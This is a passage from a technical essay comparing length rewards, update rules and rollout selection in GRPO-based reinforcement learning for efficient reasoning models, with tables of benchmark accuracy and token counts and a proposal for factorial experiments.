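After each batch, $\lambda$ rises if the average length was over budget and falls if it was under. When the model stays within the budget, $\lambda$ drops to zero and training reverts to ordinary GRPO. At any given step, though, the model is training on a length reward. ACOER also adjusts its coefficient during training, and it describes its method as reward design.

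The averages below cover AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. The LACONIC budget was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for the DeepSeek model.

| Method | DeepScaleR-1.5B (% / tokens) | DeepSeek 1.5B (% / tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 / 5,176 | 46.7 / 9,940 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.4 / 3,484 | 44.5 / 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.2 / 3,277 | 43.6 / 4,382 |
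| ThinkPrune | 49.7 / 2,819 | 43.9 / 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3 / 2,462 | 44.6 / 2,914 |

LACONIC was the most accurate trained model in both columns and used the fewest tokens of those listed. Training cut responses off at 4,000 tokens, so plain GRPO already had an implicit length penalty. LACONIC's adjustable length penalty cut token use by a further 29% and 40% without lowering accuracy below GRPO's.

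The effect of $\lambda$ varies less smoothly than the formula suggests. LACONIC keeps GRPO's group normalisation, so $\lambda$ cancels in groups where every answer is correct, and there it matters only whether $\lambda$ is zero or positive. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. It limits the loss from ignoring unused budget to $B$ divided by the maximum length, which is 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000.

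An ablation shows that the shape of the cost function matters even within a constrained objective. With a linear cost, which also rewarded the model for staying under budget, responses collapsed early in training. That run finished at 47.4% with 3,281 tokens, while the version that gave no reward for unused budget reached 48.3% with 2,119 tokens.

**Accuracy at every budget.** Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?*, define an objective that never mentions the length of a response. They stop the model after $L$ tokens, make it answer, and add up its accuracy over every possible $L$. Since checking thousands of stopping points would be too slow, their method, REO-RL, uses a handful and weights them to approximate the full sum. Each response then earns

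$$R = \sum_i c_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the answer after $L_i$ tokens is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is roughly the width of the range that $L_i$ represents.

With stopping points at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, a response earns 92% of the maximum if it leads to the right answer from 4,000 tokens onwards, 63% if it does so from 16,000, and 25% if it needs all 32,000. The objective has become an unusual length reward. It depends on when the model could first answer correctly, not on when it stops, so it doesn't penalise checking an answer afterwards.

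Gao and colleagues compared REO-RL with other rewards on four models. The two DeepSeek models had already been trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and average token count across AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva.

| Method | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.9 / 10,809 | 64.4 / 11,283 | 70.1 / 11,922 | 71.3 / 12,309 |
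| REO-RL | 48.8 / 6,874 | 62.9 / 5,966 | 67.2 / 8,206 | 68.9 / 7,250 |
| Arora and Zanette | 48.4 / 8,264 | 63.7 / 7,798 | 69.1 / 11,464 | 70.1 / 9,835 |
| O1-Pruner's reward | 48.4 / 6,237 | 63.9 / 6,872 | 66.1 / 12,221 | 71.0 / 12,658 |
| 4,000-token limit | 43.4 / 3,317 | 54.1 / 2,677 | 57.0 / 6,584 | 61.2 / 5,382 |

REO-RL shortened all four models' responses by 31% to 47%, but the three larger models lost 1.5 to 2.9 points of accuracy. O1-Pruner's reward achieved a similar trade-off on the DeepSeek models. Gao and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the gap between a model's accuracy and the best known accuracy, summed over all budgets up to 16,000 tokens. REO-RL reduced that gap by 56% to 76%, but the measure favours REO-RL because the method trains models to reduce that gap.

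In the last row, the 7B model lost ten points with the same nominal limit of 4,000 tokens, so DLER's results don't show that truncation is always harmless. The 7B run started from a stronger model and used a different training recipe, and the table can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### In the classical sense, a length penalty changes the objective

Reinforcement learning has an older test of whether an extra reward is only a training aid. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell studied "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide an agent towards a goal. They proved that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task if it has the form

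$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, assigns a number to each state, and the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. They also proved the converse: a shaping reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

For a language model, the state is the text so far. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over a response add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. All finished responses have the same final potential, so all responses to a question receive the same total shaping reward and their ranking doesn't change. A trainer could subtract 0.0001 for each token and still satisfy the condition, but only by adding the full amount back when the response ended. A length penalty is not added back, so it doesn't satisfy the condition.

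Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose a model can learn to be right 95% of the time using 4,000 tokens, or 90% of the time using 2,000. A correctness reward favours the longer policy. With a per-token discount of $\gamma = 0.9999$, the less accurate policy scores higher, at 0.74 against 0.64. The longer policy scores higher again only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.99997. Arora and Zanette's proof that their penalty does not reduce accuracy rules out this trade-off by assuming that the model can produce any distribution of responses. Even under that assumption, the penalty changes which of the equally accurate policies is best, as its designers intend.

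By this standard, choosing a reward is choosing an objective. Truncating at 4,000 tokens gives a different objective from truncating at 8,000. Subtracting the group mean is a central part of what papers call GRPO's objective, but it only reduces noise and doesn't change the objective. The claim that objectives matter more than rewards makes better sense if it is about update rules, meaning that how a trainer estimates and applies the gradient matters more than which length penalty it uses.

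### What no fixed reward can reproduce

Some effects of the update rule remain after all these translations. The equivalence with $F(p)$ assumes many rollouts, rewards of 0 or 1, and one update per batch, but real training departs from each of these assumptions.

Small groups limit the update. At $p = 0.99$, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers and produce no update, so GRPO's weight is 3.7 in practice instead of 10. Ignoring wrong answers also adds noise, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues expect a method that ignores them to produce poor updates. On-policy SFT still does well, perhaps because the extra noise does little harm when rollouts come from a model that usually succeeds.

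With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation breaks the equivalence. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the average reward, $p$. This is no longer true once responses can also earn 0.5. A model that always earns 0.5 and a model that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise have the same average, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.5. GRPO's average update is then generally not the gradient of any function, so training doesn't steadily maximise any quantity. Most length rewards are graded and have this problem. Truncation avoids it by keeping rewards at 0 or 1, which is an advantage under GRPO regardless of how well truncation measures brevity.

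Clipping is harder still to express as a reward. It acts on individual tokens and depends on how far each token's probability has moved since the model wrote the response, whereas the reward is one number for the whole response. DLER's higher clipping limit therefore has no equivalent reward. DRPO's separation of correct from wrong answers also changes the update, although it includes a length reward.

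### Choosing which rollouts to learn from

QLPO (Chen and colleagues, July 2026) trains on eight of every 16 rollouts, without changing the reward or the formula for advantages. It keeps about three short responses for every long one among the correct rollouts, and about three long responses for every short one among the incorrect rollouts. Chen and colleagues describe it as a selector and contrast it with reward shaping.

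In expectation, the selection does resemble a length reward. Suppose eight of the 16 responses are correct. QLPO keeps three of the four short correct ones and one of the four long ones, and does the reverse for the wrong ones. Selecting at random would keep half of each. Relative to random selection, the average weights on the four kinds of response are as follows:

| | Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
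|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average weight under QLPO | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the four kinds would give weights in the same proportions after subtracting the mean. When a group's answers are all correct, however, a graded length reward would still favour shorter ones, and GRPO would magnify that effect, while QLPO's advantages are all zero. Selection also never makes a correct answer's advantage negative.

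Chen and colleagues ran a useful control, because QLPO samples twice as many responses as their standard GRPO. The averages below cover five benchmarks.

| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 58.4 | 12,419 | 1.00 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 58.2 | 14,734 | 2.13 |
| QLPO, 8 of 16 rollouts | 58.4 | 8,090 | 1.04 |

Selecting among the sampled responses shortened the model's answers, but just sampling more of them did not. QLPO also halved answer length on Qwen2.5-3B at the same accuracy. Removing every long correct response from the update hurt performance.

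Selection counts as part of the data in *DeepSeekMath*'s scheme of data, reward and algorithm. If we compared only rewards and objectives, we would have to attribute the savings from selection arbitrarily to one or the other.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can still ask which practical choice makes the larger difference, as long as they define the choices by what the trainer does and not by the words "objective" and "reward". The right design is a factorial experiment, which trains every combination of the options. A small version would cross three choices:

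- **Update rule:** GRPO as published, or GRPO with batch normalisation and the higher clipping limit.
- **Length reward:** truncation, or a graded reward such as Kimi's.
- **Selection:** all rollouts, or QLPO's subset.

That makes eight combinations. With three strengths of each reward and three runs of each setting, the experiment needs 72 training runs.

GDPO's four runs on the 7B model form a small factorial design, crossing two update rules with two rewards. On AIME 2024, the two changes helped about equally, but changing the update rule added 1.5 points more under the better reward. Factorial designs are useful partly because they reveal such interactions. DLER also claims an interaction, that a good update rule makes the choice of reward less important. But the four GDPO runs didn't match response lengths. Varying the strength of each reward would let researchers compare accuracy at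 equal length.

The update rules also need separate tuning. On a question with $p = 0.9$, the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6, but only 0.18 without dividing by the standard deviation. A learning rate that suits one rule may be wrong for the other, so tuning only one biases the comparison towards it. Ayoub and colleagues tuned their settings for training without a discount and then reused them with it, which makes their positive result for discounting more convincing.

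Every combination should use the same amount of computation, but there are several ways to count it. Shorter responses mean fewer training tokens per step, so Ayoub and colleagues gave the discounted runs more rollouts where the difference mattered. Dynamic sampling and QLPO both discard responses they have already generated. Counting all generated tokens, including discarded ones, would measure these methods the same way.

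Each update rule also needs a control run with a reward unrelated to correctness or length. Chaudhry included such runs, using the same questions, settings and random seed as one of the GRPO runs. The original model scored 67.3%, which rose to 78.7% after training with a correctness reward but fell to 63.7% with a reward for formatting alone and 47.7% with random rewards. In an efficiency experiment, any change in length under random rewards would come from the update rule or the response limit, and researchers could subtract it before attributing the remaining change to a length reward.

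Finally, the token limit in the tests has to be high enough for models to finish their answers. On Chaudhry's harder test set, 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses hit the limit, and Chaudhry drew no conclusions from that set. An efficiency study should test at several token budgets and train past the early dip in accuracy. If the gap between truncation and Kimi's reward then shrank to the level of run-to-run noise under the better update rule, but stayed large under plain GRPO, DLER's claim would hold for those two rewards. If the gap were the same under both rules, reward design would matter independently of the update rule.
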